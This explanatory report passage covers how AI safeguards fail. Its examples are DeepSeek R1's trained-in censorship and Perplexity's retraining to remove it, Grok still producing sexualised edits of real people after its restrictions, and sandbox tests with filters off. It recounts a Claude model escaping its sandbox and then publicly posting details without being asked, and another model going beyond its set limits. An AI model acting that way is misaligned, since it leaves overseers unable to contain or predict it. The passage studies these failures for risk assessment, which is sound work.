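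Some of the censorship remained without the filter. Wired found that R1 could still refuse a question or give an answer close to the Chinese government's position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically by collecting questions that R1 declined even when run locally but that other models answered. These refusals therefore came from R1's weights.

DeepSeek had therefore used both training and a filter. Removing the filter showed that the training had done a good deal, but not everything.

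The American search company Perplexity then tried to train out the remaining censorship, releasing a version called R1 1776 in February 2025. Experts had identified about 300 censored topics for the project, and the company had gathered some 40,000 prompts. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on these topics without losing reasoning ability. The company was testing its own work, but the result agrees with other researchers' findings that modest further training can undo a model's learned refusal of harmful requests. A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately loses control of the filter, and anyone who wants to change the trained behaviour can soon do so. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

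#### Grok's image restrictions

Grok's image restrictions of January 2026 left a gap, even though nobody had published the model's weights. Since late December, users of the social network X had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

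X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that it had blocked all users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Grok's public account stopped posting large numbers of such pictures, so anyone judging the fix by what appeared on X would have seen a clear improvement.

Reuters then tested the Grok chatbot itself. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised changes, often saying the person in the picture hadn't agreed. In the first round, soon after the announcement, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In a second round later in January, it complied with 29 of 43. Rival chatbots declined the same requests.

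The two rounds used different requests, so the drop from 82% to 67% may not mean much. Both figures are far too high for a system whose owner had just restricted this behaviour. The image model would clearly still produce such images when asked, and the new restriction worked mainly at the access point the public had been watching. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had also retrained the model, but any retraining hadn't worked well enough to matter.

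This is a mild example of the hidden and uncontained case. Visible bad outputs fell much more than the model's tendency to produce them, and journalists had to test the model deliberately to reveal the difference.

### Testing and internal use with the safeguards off

Developers also turn filters off themselves to test a model's hacking skill, and often for staff who work on the model. Containment then usually depends on a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it.

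Sandboxes fail too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 forerunner of Mythos 5, describes a test in which researchers asked an early version to try to escape its sandbox and contact one of them, and it succeeded. The escape is evidence of capability, because the researchers had asked for it. But the model then posted details of what it had done on several public websites without being asked, which is evidence of propensity.

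In both the incidents that outside evaluators caught later in the year and GPT-5.6 Sol's pursuit of OpenAI's decoy targets, a model given a technical task went beyond the limits set for it.

An output filter like the one around Fable might have interrupted some of this work, because hacking is one of the subjects it covers. But the filter checks for dangerous cybersecurity content, not for whether the model followed its instructions, so it could not detect that a particular file was out of bounds. In a test where hacking was the assignment, it would have stopped the permitted steps along with the forbidden one.

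These incidents should also count for more in a developer's overall estimate of risk than their small consequences suggest. A company can reasonably argue that its filters prevent customers from misusing a dangerous model, but it can't make that argument about its own use of the model with the filters off. The estimate then has to rest on the model's tendencies and capabilities and on the quality of the sandbox and monitoring. An escape shows that the sandbox was weaker than its builders thought, and an unrequested action shows that the model's behaviour was less predictable than they thought.

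There are reasons to read these results more calmly. Researchers designed many of these situations to encourage the behaviour and found it because they were looking for it, and developers can still work on a fault found in a sandbox before release. These are also reasons to run such tests with the filters off.
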